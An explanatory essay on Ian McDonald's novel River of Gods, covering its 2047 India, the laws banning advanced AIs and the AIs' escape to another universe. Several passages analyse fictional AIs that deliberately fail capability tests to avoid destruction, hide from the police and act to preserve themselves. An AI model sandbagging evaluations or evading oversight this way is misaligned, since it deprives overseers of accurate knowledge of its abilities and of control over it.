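# The departure of the aeais: the ending of Ian McDonald's River of Gods

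## What kind of world do the aeais want to leave?

*River of Gods* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Ian McDonald, published in Britain by Simon & Schuster in 2004. It is set in India in August 2047, a hundred years after independence, when the country has split into rival states and the rains have failed. Artificial intelligences, which McDonald calls "aeais" (a phonetic spelling of "AIs"), work in all sorts of trades, and the law requires the destruction of any that grow too capable. At the climax, the most advanced aeais try to leave for another universe instead of fighting people for this one. How this India treats them has a lot to do with why they might prefer to leave.

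McDonald moved from Manchester to Northern Ireland when he was five and stayed. By 2004 he had been publishing fiction for two decades, and his Chaga books had already moved the old story of first contact with aliens to Africa. In Locus' *Ian McDonald* (2006), an interview, he recalled how India came up at a lunch in 1999 with his agent John Parker and his editor John Jarrold. Over quite a lot of wine, they talked about how good Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* (1901) is. The novel follows an orphan boy through the crowds and spy games of British India. McDonald asked why nobody had written a science fiction equivalent, and Jarrold told him that was his job.

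In SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, he said he began the research that year and the writing in 2003, after a trip that included three days sailing down the Ganges into Varanasi. He had also been saving web pages about the outsourcing boom. A soap opera has a major part in the novel, and he told Locus he was delighted that call centres gave their Indian staff British names and showed them old British soap operas so that they could chat with customers on hold.

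The book won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel and was nominated for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award. Pyr published an American edition in March 2006. McDonald, a Belfast writer, told SFFWorld about one long online argument over who this westerner thought he was, but said the general Indian verdict was "not bad for a firangi" (foreigner). Banerjee (2016) argues in *Crossing the Border* that the India books have flaws but depart from the Orientalism usual in Western science fiction.

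### A divided country without rain

Pyr counts twelve semi-independent nations and one and a half billion people in this India. Two nations matter for the plot. Bharat has its capital at Varanasi, on the Ganges, and most of the novel happens there. Awadh, upstream, has its capital at Delhi. The monsoon has failed for three years, Awadh has dammed the river and is massing troops, and Bharat is close to war over the water. The states of Bengal are towing ice from the Antarctic. Shenoy (2016) singles out this detail in *What’ll India look like in 2047*, an Indian reader's appreciation of the book.

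In the opening chapter, reprinted on Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page, a gangster named Shiv has just put a woman's corpse in the shrunken river, and it drifts through a city of eleven million. On the streets, vendors sell water by the bottle, the cup and the sip. A local hotel pays five Brahmin priests twenty thousand rupees a month each to pray to the river every night, and McDonald notes that the money makes them no less zealous. Corporate towers stand behind the old pilgrim city, and beyond them a hundred thousand people are building a new government quarter that everyone calls Ranapur, after the ruling Rana family. McDonald also tells the legend that the city began where the Jyotirlinga, the god Shiva's pillar of light, burst out of the earth.

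This society readily adopts new technology. Rich parents buy genetically engineered children who live twice as long as other people and age half as fast. Some adults give up their sex and become "nutes", a neutral third gender. Robots collect debts, dropping on defaulters from the sky.

### The Hamilton Acts

The limits on aeais come from America. McDonald's clearest account of how those limits reach India is in his 2005 companion story, *The Little Goddess*. Its narrator is a Nepali girl who ends up smuggling aeais out of Delhi on processors that surgeons have threaded through her brain, so the reader sees the law mostly from the side of the people evading it. By her own uncertain dates, the smuggling happens around 2045, a couple of years before the events of the novel.

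The Hamilton Acts outlaw aeais above a set level of ability, and the United States wants other governments to ratify them. Awadh has good reason to refuse, because its economy depends on software. In return for ratifying, it would get Most Favored Nation status, a promise of better trade terms. The Awadhi parliament is due to vote at ten in the morning, and the prime minister and the American ambassador are to announce the trade package at noon the same day.

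McDonald's characters see Washington's objection as religious. Ashok, the software baron who employs the girl, grumbles that Americans keep talking about "the mockery of a human soul" while buying Awadh's best aeais for their cryptography. *A journey into India's future* (Grant, 2006), a review of the novel, gives a second motive, the fear that such machines will surpass their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. The review also describes the ban as a United Nations decree. In the companion story, the ban spreads by trade deal, one parliament at a time, and that version is safer to rely on because McDonald wrote it.

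Sources disagree about which aeais are illegal. Some summaries of the novel put the limit at level 2.5, and Shenoy puts it at level 3. Vector (2006), the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, says Awadh outlaws everything above 2.8. The companion story doesn't settle the question, but it suggests where the confusion might come from. Before the law arrives, Ashok passes on 2.5 as a rumour, and newspaper columnists expect a ban on anything brighter than a langur monkey. Bharat then sets its own limit at 2.8. Ashok explains that a level 2.8 aeai can pass as human 99 percent of the time (Vector says 95 percent), which makes it far more intelligent than a langur. For events in Varanasi, 2.8 has the best support, though it comes from the companion story and not the novel. Shenoy's "level 3" may echo "Generation Three", the term for the illegal aeais that drive the plot and far exceed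 human intelligence.

Some summaries put the legal limit at 2.5 and one puts it at 3, but they agree that it marks the point where a machine can pass the Turing test, meaning it can converse well enough for a person to take it for human. The aeai who stars in Bharat's favourite soap opera tells a journalist that any aeai clever enough to pass the test is also "smart enough to know to fail it". This makes the test a poor legal boundary, because an aeai well past the limit has good reason to fail deliberately when its existence is at stake. The test catches those that answer honestly or aren't quite clever enough to hide their ability.

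The Krishna Cops, named after the Hindu god, handle enforcement. In McDonald's story they patrol railway platforms and airports with robots, scan passengers' skulls with a device worn on the hand, and carry guns that can kill both humans and aeais. They pursue illegal aeais and the people who keep or carry them. Officers use special software to destroy an illegal aeai completely. This is called "excommunication", a word that in a church means only expulsion from the sacraments.

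The law can make an aeai an outlaw overnight, even if it has done nothing new. In *The Djinn's Wife*, another companion story, the aeai A.J. Rao works as a diplomat, acts in the soap opera and has married a human dancer in Delhi. Vector's reviewer observes that Rao instantly becomes a rogue when Awadh signs the Acts.

Bharat never signs, but it does not want to antagonise America either, so it settles on a half-hearted compromise. It bans aeais above 2.8, licenses everything below, and posts Krishna Cops at the stations and airports. The smuggler girl compares this to trying "to hold back the Ganga with your fingers". Awadh's crackdown drives software over the border into Bharat's data-havens, businesses that shelter data and programs from foreign law. By August 2047 the Generation Three aeais, the most advanced minds on the planet, are hiding in these havens too.

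### A society that needs what it destroys

Bharat's reluctance is mostly about money. *Town and Country*, a soap opera with no human cast, is its national obsession and its great export. Aeais play both the characters and the actors who supposedly play them because, as McDonald told SFFWorld, the gossip columns matter as much as the show. Ashok reckons that licensing deals for *Town and Country* bring in a quarter of Bharat's foreign exchange. He is a talker and has software to sell, so the figure may be too high, but nobody in the story doubts that Bharat's economy depends partly on its aeais.

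The same goes for less glamorous work. Over one season, the girl in McDonald's story carries accountants, a tax consultant, a wedding planner, an air traffic controller and machine-soldiers across the border in her head. The first aeai she carries is a level 2.6 astrology program, which would be contraband under a limit of 2.5. Ashok calls it "not very smart, really". It knows horoscopes and believes it lives among the stars. On her last run she carries a medical aeai, and on a bus in Nepal it recognises coeliac disease in a screaming baby whose mother has been feeding her bread. A few pages earlier, a police robot in Varanasi chases down a young woman from the smuggling ring and cuts off her head. Nobody is hunting the robot, since machines of that sort, which an older character describes as clever enough to fly and hunt and not much else, are well within the legal limit.

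In *River of Gods*, the state needs clever aeais of its own to excommunicate those it considers too clever. Mr Nandha, the Krishna Cop, uses aeais to hunt other aeais. Shenoy lists some of them, Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra, all Hindu deities, and describes them as more powerful than the ones he destroys. That can be true only of ordinary rogues, since Nandha ends up pursuing a Generation Three. The reviewer for Strange Horizons describes his weapon as a "god gun" that holds digital versions of the gods and can bring down both people and machines. The same reviewer finds it ironic that Nandha, the character closest to the divine, sees nothing sacred in his quarry and treats it purely as a threat. One could also read him as a conscientious officer doing what the statute requires.

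### Ten people, each with a piece of it

Pyr's synopsis lists nine people and then a tenth, a girl called Aj, but not all of them matter to the ending.

Thomas Lull, an American scientist and authority on artificial life, has left his career and is hiding in a village on the coast of Kerala, in southern India. Lisa Durnau, also a scientist, comes to India to find him because she believes he can explain something inside an asteroid. Before she arrives, Lull meets Aj, a young woman searching for her biological parents. Aj knows things about strangers that nobody has told her, and she can stop military robots by raising her hand. Lull feels he has to protect her and joins her search.

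Besides Mr Nandha, the characters in Varanasi include Najia Askarzadah, a Swedish-Afghan reporter who badly wants to witness history and who gets her interview with the aeai soap star. Vishram Ray is a playboy and would-be stand-up comedian. His father renounces the world and leaves him Ray Power, an energy company trying to draw power from other universes. Shaheen Badoor Khan advises Bharat's prime minister, Sajida Rana, and is the only Muslim in her Hindu government. McDonald told SFFWorld that he came to respect Khan, who outgrew the part planned for him. Khan's secret attachment to Tal, a nute who designs sets for *Town and Country*, gives the government's enemies what they need to bring it down.

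McDonald used so many viewpoints for practical reasons. He wanted the breadth of John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), which he had read as a teenager and remembered as one of the first science fiction futures that felt lived in. He told SFFWorld that a single narrator would have meant either huge lumps of explanation or a flat, unconvincing India. He thought of the Indian story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and is sure it is a tree trunk or a snake.

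The plot also required it. McDonald explained that the novel centers on a huge conspiracy, which works only if it is very hard for any one person to see all of it. So Vishram learns about the power project, Lisa about the asteroid, Najia about the soap opera and Khan about the fall of the government, and for most of the book these look like separate stories. They merge in the last part, "Ensemble", which is about 150 pages long. The Strange Horizons reviewer admired how it joins them.

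Each character therefore judges what the aeais want from only part of the evidence. Nandha's evidence, which is all crime scenes, is very different from Najia's. Only the reader can compare what the different characters know. McDonald said that several of the characters reach a satisfying end to their own stories without ever seeing the bigger picture.

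## How do the aeais come to surpass people, and what do they want?

McDonald arrived at his aeais by disagreeing with the usual picture of AI. In Lightspeed's *Interview: Ian McDonald*, which began as a podcast some years after the novel, he complained that people imagine "a brain in a box" that thinks the way they do and about the same things. He argued that human intelligence evolved under particular pressures, and that everything that makes people human is a response to their physical and social world. A mind in a box has had none of that, so if it thought like a person, it would be a copy of an intelligence and hardly one in its own right.

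Software faces different pressures from a human mind. A human mind is stuck in one place at one time, and what it knows decays. A program can move only if somebody carries the computer it runs on or if it copies itself to another machine, but then it can go on copying itself endlessly. Unlike a person, a program that goes from Delhi to Varanasi may well leave its original behind, so travelling and reproducing can be the same act. Death is different too, because killing one copy doesn't kill the program as long as another is running somewhere.

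The more McDonald read about AI, the more it seemed to him to resemble Hindu thinking. Small gods combine into bigger gods, and those into bigger ones still, up to the Trimurti, the trinity of Brahma, Vishnu and Shiva. He thought a huge artificial intelligence might work the same way, with thousands of lesser ones inside it, none of them "totally conscious that they were part of a bigger consciousness". Neurons aren't aware that they belong to a person either, but McDonald's version is odder because the parts have minds too, and possibly jobs. An accounting aeai could do people's taxes for years without knowing that it was part of a larger intelligence.

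McDonald said the model pleased him aesthetically. It gives a novelist a way to imagine a mind that isn't built like a human one, but it predicts nothing about real computers. He returned to the pattern in his Turkish novel, *The Dervish House*, after seeing large Hebrew letters made of smaller ones in an exhibition at the British Museum. One reader on Worlds Without End thought the analogy worked because mythology shows that people have been considering other ways of thinking and being for millennia.

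### Twenty thousand times what?

By 2047 few of the most advanced aeais, the Generation Threes, remain. A Goodreads review describes India as harbouring "the last few advanced aeais".

One of the Generation Threes grew out of the soap opera *Town and Country*. The show is layered somewhat like the pantheon, with invented actors playing its invented characters. Something has to keep all those lives consistent, and a system that did this well would learn a great deal about people. The Generation Threes also deal with the human world through money and politics. The Goodreads reader notes that they act through virtual avatars and invest heavily in Ray Power.

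Mark Teppo, who reviewed the novel for Strange Horizons, puts the "existential framework" of the Generation Threes at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline. An existential framework has no unit of measurement, so the figure isn't a sort of IQ score. His comparison of how people and aeais perceive is more useful. A person has a single point of perception, while a Generation Three has "legions of nodes acting in concert" all over the world's networks. On that description, the aeais surpass people partly in breadth. A Generation Three could be present in thousands of places at once and combine what it learned in all of them, whereas a person struggles to follow two conversations.

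This also helps with the plot, because something already in every room could see a conspiracy that is too big for any one human character to see.

### Alterre, and a question from Aj

Thomas Lull's best-known work is Alterre, a simulation of evolution on an alternative Earth. In simulations like this, simple digital creatures copy themselves with small random changes, and those that do better in their simulated surroundings leave more copies. Over a long enough run, complicated creatures can appear that no programmer designed. Alterre puts into practice the argument McDonald made in the interview, that what a mind becomes depends on what it had to cope with. Lisa Durnau notices an apocalyptic crisis in Alterre well before she understands why anyone would want to send her after its inventor.

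At least one Generation Three has its roots in television, so the Goodreads reviewer who calls Lull the aeais' "parent" probably gives him too much credit. But Lull did fight for them in a way, since he vanished four years before the story after apparently losing the battle against the laws restricting AI, according to Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald’s River of Gods*.

So Lull is the right man for Aj to ask, "Have we reached the singularity?" The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word in 1993. It refers to the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and people can no longer foresee what happens next. Lull is startled to hear it from Aj and asks what she understands by it. In *Rich and Dazzling*, couchtomoon (2015) praised the novel for never using the word, but then searched the ebook and found it four times.

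Anders Monsen, who reviewed the book in 2007 for *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, thought the singularity mattered far more here than in the cyberpunk novels that *River of Gods* otherwise resembles. Both reviewers have a point, because McDonald hardly names the singularity, yet it is present throughout the book. If the singularity means that minds far beyond the human level exist, then the answer to Aj's question is yes, and has been for some time. Hardly anyone has noticed, because these minds have excellent reasons to keep quiet, and people still haggle over water and watch their soap.

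### Smart enough to fail

In the novel's most quoted line, the aeai star of *Town and Country* explains to Najia Askarzadah how the aeais come to surpass people: a machine that could pass the Turing test also knows better than to pass it. Shenoy remarks that Najia misses the importance of this. The line is now also quoted outside the novel, and Goodreads' *River of Gods Quotes* gives it with the ordinary spelling "AI", so that it reads like a general truth about computers.

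Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a benchmark for human-level intelligence. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about AI, explains that a human judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a human decoy, without seeing either. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Under the Hamilton Acts, a machine that passes must be destroyed, so it has a reason to fail that it didn't have in Turing's version.

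A level 2.8 aeai passes as human 99 percent of the time, and Green Man Review gives 75 percent for a level 2.5. An aeai that could fool nearly every judge could deliberately give wooden answers in some of its conversations, score 75 percent and get a licence. Its record would look the same as a real 2.5's, so a score shows only the minimum a machine can do. Repeating the test doesn't help as long as the aeai knows what the test is for. A cleverer aeai can also better judge how a duller one would answer, so the examiner is most likely to be wrong about the machines the law was written to catch.

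A further problem with the scale is that no aeai can pass for human more than a hundred percent of the time. Level 2.8 is already close to that limit, so the scale cannot distinguish an aeai that is as good as a person from one that is thousands of times beyond. Irenees, a website of resources on peace, describes the novel's AIs as smarter than people as well as indistinguishable from them, but the test measures only whether they are indistinguishable.

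There's a decent argument that the soap star's remark is true. To pass for human, a machine has to work out what the judge expects and what would give it away, and it needs the same knowledge to fail convincingly. A reader on LibraryCat, an online library catalogue, thinks both abilities arrive at generation 2.5. But to fail on purpose, an aeai also has to know that it is being tested, know what happens to those that pass, and care about the outcome. It's hard to imagine the level 2.6 astrology program from *The Little Goddess* doing that. The remark fits aeais like the soap star better than it fits every aeai above generation 2.5. In reality, some recent AI models show signs of recognising when somebody is testing them.

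If testing doesn't work, the Krishna Cops have to wait for an aeai to do something. One of Mr Nandha's cases, which LibraryCat's readers quote, starts at a factory, where a worker has panicked and run into the alley shouting about a djinn, a spirit of fire. A police sergeant tells Nandha this, and Nandha silently corrects him. Nandha would call it a meme, a "non-material replicator", in the same class as jokes, rumours and nursery rhymes. His definition leaves out what the thing might think or want. He also counts gods as replicators, so he compares gods and aeais as McDonald does, but for him the comparison is a reason to respect neither.

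Police work of this sort finds the aeais that frighten factory hands but misses those that do nothing frightening. The Krishna Cops would act roughly like the predators in Alterre, removing careless aeais over the years and leaving careful ones to keep copying themselves. The pantheon model makes their job harder. If a Generation Three consists of thousands of smaller aeais that don't know they belong to it, each of those might be legal and could take its test honestly, so an inspector could license them all without detecting the Generation Three.

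### What it wanted from Najia

The aeais last until 2047 by hiding, but McDonald writes little about what they want to survive for. A Goodreads reviewer who liked the AIs more than anything else in the book complained that their own story gets about three pages near the end before McDonald rushes on. The best evidence of what they want is what one of them does to Najia.

Early on, Najia interviews an aeai's avatar, the human face it puts on to talk to people. It tells her "I am made of memory" and asks how that makes it different from her. Later the aeai takes an interest in her memories and shows her a childhood she had suppressed. Najia eventually decides that its curiosity was real and rather touching, and that it was neither being cruel nor playing for time. She sees it as "a djinn made of stories" trying to understand something outside its own craft. It wanted "something it could believe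 it had not made up itself".

Such a specific desire makes sense for an aeai that grew out of a soap opera and has spent its existence among people it invented. It can have any plot it likes, but every plot is its own work. Nobody wrote Najia's childhood, and even she had stopped telling herself the story.

But this is Najia's theory, and she isn't a neutral judge. She is a reporter who goes looking for trouble. In another scene she admits to herself that she loves danger because it looks like an action movie, and then thinks, "Life is not drama." She may be quick to forgive an aeai for being hungry for real life. Others might be slower to forgive it, because its interest led it to bring back a childhood she had put out of her mind, presumably for a reason.

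Monsen gives a much colder reading, describing the AIs as being as indifferent to human concerns as humans are to ants. This comparison may fit the scene better than it first seems to. Some people devote their careers to ants and find them fascinating, yet still pin specimens to a board. Similarly, an aeai could want very much to know what Najia's childhood was like without caring much how she felt about being shown it.

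Monsen's more serious complaint is that the novel breaks its own rule. The characters keep repeating the theory that AIs aren't human and won't think like humans, but the AIs then behave like humans, or like the gods and monsters that humans made up in their own image. They see themselves as "auto-created", and so free of the limits their makers set, which Monsen finds a very human attitude. He is partly right, because a novelist who models his machines on a pantheon will give them some of the gods' temperament along with their structure. But in McDonald's theory a mind is shaped by its surroundings, so an artificial mind need not be alien in every way. The *Town and Country* aeai was surrounded by love affairs, betrayals and the appetites of an audience, so it had more reason than anything else in the book to pick up human habits. Readers also meet it mostly through avatars, which it designed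 for dealing with people.

### Aj

Aj, whom Monsen describes as a young girl who communicates with the AIs, is the closest the aeais come to having a body. Her powers look supernatural, and according to Shenoy, they include seeing the past and the future and looking into people's lives. They seem less so if we take literally Teppo's phrase for what haunts her, a "whispering data flow". The networks of 2047 hold a great deal of information about everybody, so a girl who could hear them would know a stranger's name and troubles without asking. She could also send an order to a military robot, and an onlooker would see only her raised hand.

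The most likely explanation is that part of an aeai is in Aj's head. This is possible in McDonald's world, since the smuggler in *The Little Goddess* carries aeais in her head. Aj's name is also a hint. It is short for Ajmer Rao, and the aeai diplomat in *The Djinn's Wife* is A.J. Rao. Rao is a common surname, so the similarity isn't proof, though McDonald may have intended it.

On that reading, the aeais made Aj what she is, and McDonald's own theory suggests what they hoped to learn. If human intelligence is a response to having a body and living among other people, then a network could not learn what being a person is like from any amount of data about people. It would have to live as one, in one place at a time, with a body that gets tired and that somebody could hurt. *Town and Country* had given the aeais many human characters, but all of them were invented, whereas Aj can walk up to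 a stranger and be surprised.

One Goodreads reviewer gave the novel five stars but would have cut the girl who wants to find her biological parents, along with Lisa Durnau, for confusing the story. The plot might well run more smoothly without the girl. But nearly everything else the aeais do in the book could be explained as self-defence, and it is hard to see what fugitives would gain from her.

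## How do the aeais leave, and what is the object in space?

The aeais leave through a machine that Ray Power, the energy company in Varanasi, has built to draw power from another universe. The object in space is most likely something they made after leaving and sent back into this universe's distant past. Most reviewers try not to spoil the ending, but they reveal enough details to work out a probable order of events, with a few gaps. In the story, the object appears first, well before anyone understands it.

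### The sphere inside Darnley 285

Lisa Durnau learns about the object after the CIA takes her from her ordinary life and sends her into space. There she hears that an asteroid called Darnley 285 is on a collision course with Earth, as it has been many times before, and that it has always changed course in time. Daley Suarez-Martin tells her that an "unidentified force" is adjusting its orbit to keep it the same distance away. A reader on LibraryCat considers this scene one of the best in the book.

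One near miss would be luck, but for the asteroid to miss Earth every time, something has to track where Earth is and correct the asteroid's course. Planets tug at asteroids and sunlight pushes them very slightly, but those forces are as likely to move an asteroid towards Earth as away from it. It's also odd that the asteroid stays close, because one hard push would have sent it away permanently if the only aim were to avoid a collision. Somebody apparently wanted people to find it once they could fly that far.

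The asteroid's core contains a grey, nearly perfect sphere known as the Tabernacle, after the tent in which the biblical Israelites housed their god. Scientists first take it for the remnant of a black hole. Sources disagree about its age. LibraryCat's readers say seven billion years and some summaries give eight, while Shenoy makes it far older than the known universe, which would mean more than 13.8 billion. Seven or eight billion has much better support, and the plot works equally well with either. The Sun and its planets are about 4.6 billion years old, so the sphere is older than the Earth.

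That makes it very strange that the sphere produces pictures of people who are alive in 2047. One Goodreads reader remembers three of them, but Green Man Review names four. The investigators can identify two, both Americans: Lisa herself, a theoretical physicist at the University of Kansas, and Thomas Lull, her mentor and former lover. The others are Mr Nandha, the Krishna Cop, and Aj, the girl who can hear the aeais' networks. According to the same review, the sphere also seems to foretell the history and future of the universe.

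The Americans therefore send Lisa to find Lull and the two strangers. She is an obvious choice because she knows him well and her own face is in the sphere. Shenoy describes Lull as the man who can explain the sphere, but he is an expert on artificial life and has never worked on asteroids or visitors from other stars. His expertise would help only if the sphere came from something like the artificial life he used to study, so readers get a hint about its origin hundreds of pages before the end.

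The Americans are also struggling to read the sphere's output. In another scene the LibraryCat reader liked, someone hires a gangster to abduct and interrogate an American agent, then mentions in passing that the Americans are decoding a thing from space that they don't understand. Escape Pod's *Book Review* adds that India is unusually well placed to translate it because it is one of the few countries that haven't banned advanced AIs. Washington has spent years pressing other governments to destroy such AIs, though they could have helped it most with the translation.

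### What Ray Power is building

Zero-point energy exists in real physics. Quantum theory holds that a system cooled as far as possible still keeps a little energy. That energy is useless, because energy does work only when it moves from a higher level to a lower one, and zero-point energy is already at the lowest level.

Ray Power hopes to get round this by using other universes. It would need a universe whose lowest energy level is higher than ours. Energy would then flow into our universe through any channel between the two, like water from a reservoir at the top of a hill, for as long as the difference lasted. A Goodreads reader explains that scientists funded by the company have produced a "pocket universe" in a laboratory and are close to tapping it for unlimited free power.

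The work requires a particle collider, a machine that smashes particles together at very high speed. Ranjit Ray, Vishram's father, built one with help from Odeco, a secretive investment firm. He then renounced worldly life and divided his company among his three sons, which reminded more than one reviewer of *King Lear*. Vishram, the comedian, received the research arm, which included the collider.

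Odeco is almost certainly a front for the aeais. If a hidden investor and the aeais are both paying for the collider, they are probably the same investor. The Goodreads reader calls the aeais' reasons for investing in Ray Power unknown. One LibraryCat reader suggests that either Odeco or N.K. Jivanjee, the Hindu fundamentalist leader trying to bring down Bharat's government, is manipulating all the characters. Jivanjee may be part of the answer too, since the aeais also work on politics.

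The arrangement makes sense for fugitives. The aeais had money, but a collider also takes land, engineers and permits, and anyone who asked for those without a good reason would attract the Krishna Cops. A power company has a good reason, because nobody in a hot country with a failing river would question an investment in cheap energy. Monsen writes that Vishram, trying to remake himself, "seals a bargain with a cybergod, or cyberdevil". Ray Power probably gets its energy in exchange for giving the aeais their opening.

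### How a power supply becomes a way out

An aeai is a program, and a program can travel as variations in the strength of a flow of energy, the way messages do over telephone wires and radio waves. So if energy can cross between two universes, information probably can too, and an aeai could send itself through as a very long message. The energy is coming in while the aeais want to go out, so the opening has to work in both directions.

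A person couldn't follow the aeais because the opening, though large enough for a message, might be far smaller than an atom. Late in the book, in a passage that Green Man Review quotes, Najia Askarzadah remembers a fairy tale with the same idea. A babysitter told her that the fairy realms sit inside each other like Russian dolls, except that each is bigger than the one around it. To reach the innermost, you have to squeeze through "a door smaller than a mustard seed". The collider is a similar door, a tiny point in a laboratory with a whole universe behind it.

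The aeais would have no computers to run on in the other universe. Monsen only hints at how McDonald deals with this, saying that the novel frees its AIs "from the bonds of electricity" and that Justina Robson's novel *Silver Screen* reaches the same solution by another route. Dependence on electricity is a serious weakness for an aeai in Bharat. According to a LibraryCat reader, the Krishna Cops excommunicate their targets with huge electromagnetic pulses, which burn out electronic equipment and destroy every copy hiding in the machines. If the aeais could live in another universe without machines, pulses could no longer threaten them. Another Goodreads reader, writing in Bulgarian, says they dream of a universe of their own.

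### The last days in Varanasi

The novel covers about three weeks, and its political crisis peaks shortly before the aeais escape. Jivanjee leads a *rath yatra*, a religious procession with an enormous chariot, and feeds damaging stories to Najia. The secret between Shaheen Badoor Khan and Tal becomes public, an assassin kills Prime Minister Sajida Rana, and her government falls. Mobs then attack Muslims and nutes in Varanasi.

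When the threads join in "Ensemble", Mr Nandha is closing in on a Generation Three. Lisa has come to India for Lull, who is travelling with Aj. They are three of the four faces, and Nandha's work is leading him, the fourth, towards them. Ray Power's machine can open its channel. The monsoon breaks over the city, three years late.

McDonald changes viewpoint faster and faster as the climax approaches, and an Italian reader on Goodreads says that by then he does it paragraph by paragraph. Escape Pod's reviewer writes that the different perspectives literally meet in "an anime-style ball of white light". Since the aeais need the collider to get out, the light is presumably the opening, and they leave at this moment. McDonald's later novella supports that reading, because in it a tower of light over Varanasi extends into another universe.

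### What the Tabernacle is

Shenoy calls the sphere an "AI construct" without elaborating. Other reviewers call it an alien artifact, which is how it looks to the Americans, but Shenoy's description fits the evidence better.

The aeais had good reason to remember all four people. Lull had created a world of evolving digital life and argued for the aeais against the law, and Lisa was his colleague. Nandha, a policeman from Varanasi, was hunting them, and Aj was as close as they ever came to being human. These were plausibly the four human faces that mattered most to a Generation Three in August 2047. An alien civilisation that died before the Sun formed could have had no interest in Nandha.

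The aeais' exit is in Varanasi, where Odeco paid for it. The sphere is inside an asteroid, so it can't be the exit and must be something that came back. This requires McDonald to assume also that time in the two universes doesn't have to match. A moment there has no obvious counterpart here, so a second opening, made from the other side, might come out at any date in our history. The aeais could leave in 2047 and still put an object into our universe seven billion years earlier.

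In order of cause, then, the aeais leave Varanasi, they or their descendants build the sphere in their new universe, and they send it into our past with the faces in it. By our calendar, the same events run in a very different order:

1. About seven billion years ago, the sphere appears in our universe.
2. Some 4.6 billion years ago, the Sun and the planets form.
3. Shortly before August 2047, the Americans find the sphere and send Lisa to India.
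4. In August 2047, the aeais who will make the sphere leave.

Nobody's face had to be predicted. By the time the aeais built the sphere, they were simply remembering people they had known.

This is a loop, but the aeais' escape doesn't seem to depend on the sphere, because Ranjit Ray built the collider with Odeco's help before Lisa went looking for anyone. Only Lisa's part is circular. She goes to India because her face is in the sphere, and her face is probably in the sphere because she went to India. The loop has no starting point, but it isn't a contradiction, since nobody changes the past and every event has a cause.

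An aeai that had lived through one particular 2047 would have a reason to pick out these four people. If the sphere foretells the future of the universe, one could avoid time travel by supposing that perhaps some ancient machine calculated all of history in advance, as a vastly better version of Alterre, Lull's simulated Earth. But the novel relies on the theory that, as Green Man Review describes it, each person's choices give birth to new universes. A machine that calculated everything would therefore find countless versions of 2047, with different people in them, and would have no reason to pick out these four.

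The sphere is also the best evidence that the escape worked, and the Americans had that evidence before the aeais left. If the aeais built the sphere after leaving, at least some of them survived the crossing.

### Aj, Mr Nandha and the people who are left

Teppo, the Strange Horizons reviewer, writes that nearly all the main characters except Nandha manage to rescue themselves from what they have done, at about the time the rain refills the Ganges. As Nandha's marriage falters, he becomes more absorbed in pursuing the Generation Three aeais. His neglected wife, Parvati, has a garden on top of their tower, and in a passage quoted by a Goodreads reader, the gardener stands in the rain wanting to take her away for good. The Bulgarian reader says that Nandha makes a great breakthrough in his career. So he probably ends the book professionally successful, though the most advanced aeais he was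 supposed to destroy have gone where he can't reach them.

What happens to Aj is harder to establish, because the reviewers who like her best are also the most careful not to give her fate away. There are signs that she dies. If part of a Generation Three is in her head, the policeman hunting it could not excommunicate the aeai and spare her, because his gun kills people as well as machines. A LibraryCat reader complains about an "unwarranted death" among the nine characters she thinks matter, one of whom never gets chapters of her own, and compares it to the deaths at the end of Suzanne Collins's *Mockingjay*. She doesn't say who dies, but Aj fits best. Her death would also explain why the aeais kept her picture next to that of the man who was after them, and why Teppo leaves Nandha unredeemed.

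Another LibraryCat reader thinks McDonald leaves the fate of one of his aeai gods a bit unclear. There were only a few Generation Threes, so it matters if one of them missed the opening. Millions of lesser aeais presumably stay behind, since routine work such as accounting still has to be done.

The survivors understand very different amounts. Lull and Lisa are best placed to understand all of it, because she knows what the Americans know about the sphere and he knows how minds like these develop. Vishram knows what his machine did and who wanted it. Najia doesn't know the physics, but by the last pages she has worked out what one aeai wanted from her, and her babysitter's story gives her a fair idea of where it went. Khan and Tal have mainly been through a political scandal and a riot, and to them the aeais' departure may have been only a bright light.

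### The pillar of light in chapter one

McDonald mentions the pillar of light on the opening pages. As the gangster Shiv rides through Varanasi in the back of his Mercedes, the narrator runs through the city's past, beginning with the legend of the Jyotirlinga. The excerpt on Worlds Without End describes the Jyotirlinga as "the divine generative energy". The mention is easy to miss because it reads like a line from a guidebook, and a few sentences later the narrator has moved on to corporate headquarters and sex tourists.

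In the traditional myth, the gods Brahma and Vishnu are arguing over which of them is supreme when an endless column of light appears between them. Brahma flies up to find its top and Vishnu digs down to find its bottom. Neither finds an end, and Shiva reveals that the column is his. Because the column has no end inside this world, it is a good image for a passage out of it. By the climax, "generative energy" also has a joking second meaning, since the light comes from a power company.

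The first scene also shows why Varanasi is the right place for the aeais to leave from. When Shiv puts the dead woman in the river, he tells her that she has attained *moksha*, which is release from the cycle of death and rebirth. Hindus travel to Varanasi to die so that they can attain it. People have thought of the city for thousands of years as a place to leave the world for good, and the aeais use it for the same purpose. The priests on the riverbank in that chapter are praying for rain, and by the end of the book both the rain and the light of the city's founding myth have come.

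Some of the section titles also hint at the ending. Shenoy notes that the fourth part is called "Tandava Nritya", after the dance with which Shiva destroys the universe so that it can begin again. Another is called "Kalki", after the last incarnation of Vishnu, who arrives to close the present age. A reader who knows these names would expect a world to end, but perhaps not that the gods would move to a new one while the old one continues.

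### Does the ending work?

Teppo calls "Ensemble" an impressive resolution that brings the whole book together. He was satisfied but wanted more, including an entire novel about Nandha. Some LibraryCat readers agree, and one found that the conclusion "packed an emotional punch". A Goodreads reader who complained about the number of viewpoints gave the book four stars mainly for its ending, even though the ending was ambiguous and left things unexplained.

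Escape Pod's reviewer was slightly disappointed and felt that the book reaches for a science-fictional twist, leaving characters readers have come to love "spinning off in poorly-defined directions". The LibraryCat reader who objected to the death felt much the same, as if someone had cut the puppets' strings. On Goodreads, one reader calls the finale a damp squib, and another, who liked the book, describes characters and plot lines "dying like flies on a sacred cow".

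These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Teppo is mostly praising the plot and the complaints are mostly about the characters. The soap opera, the power company, the asteroid and the manhunt do turn out to be one story. But a twist that explains everything at once takes up a lot of room, and with so many main characters' stories to finish in 150 pages, some were bound to get less space than they deserved.

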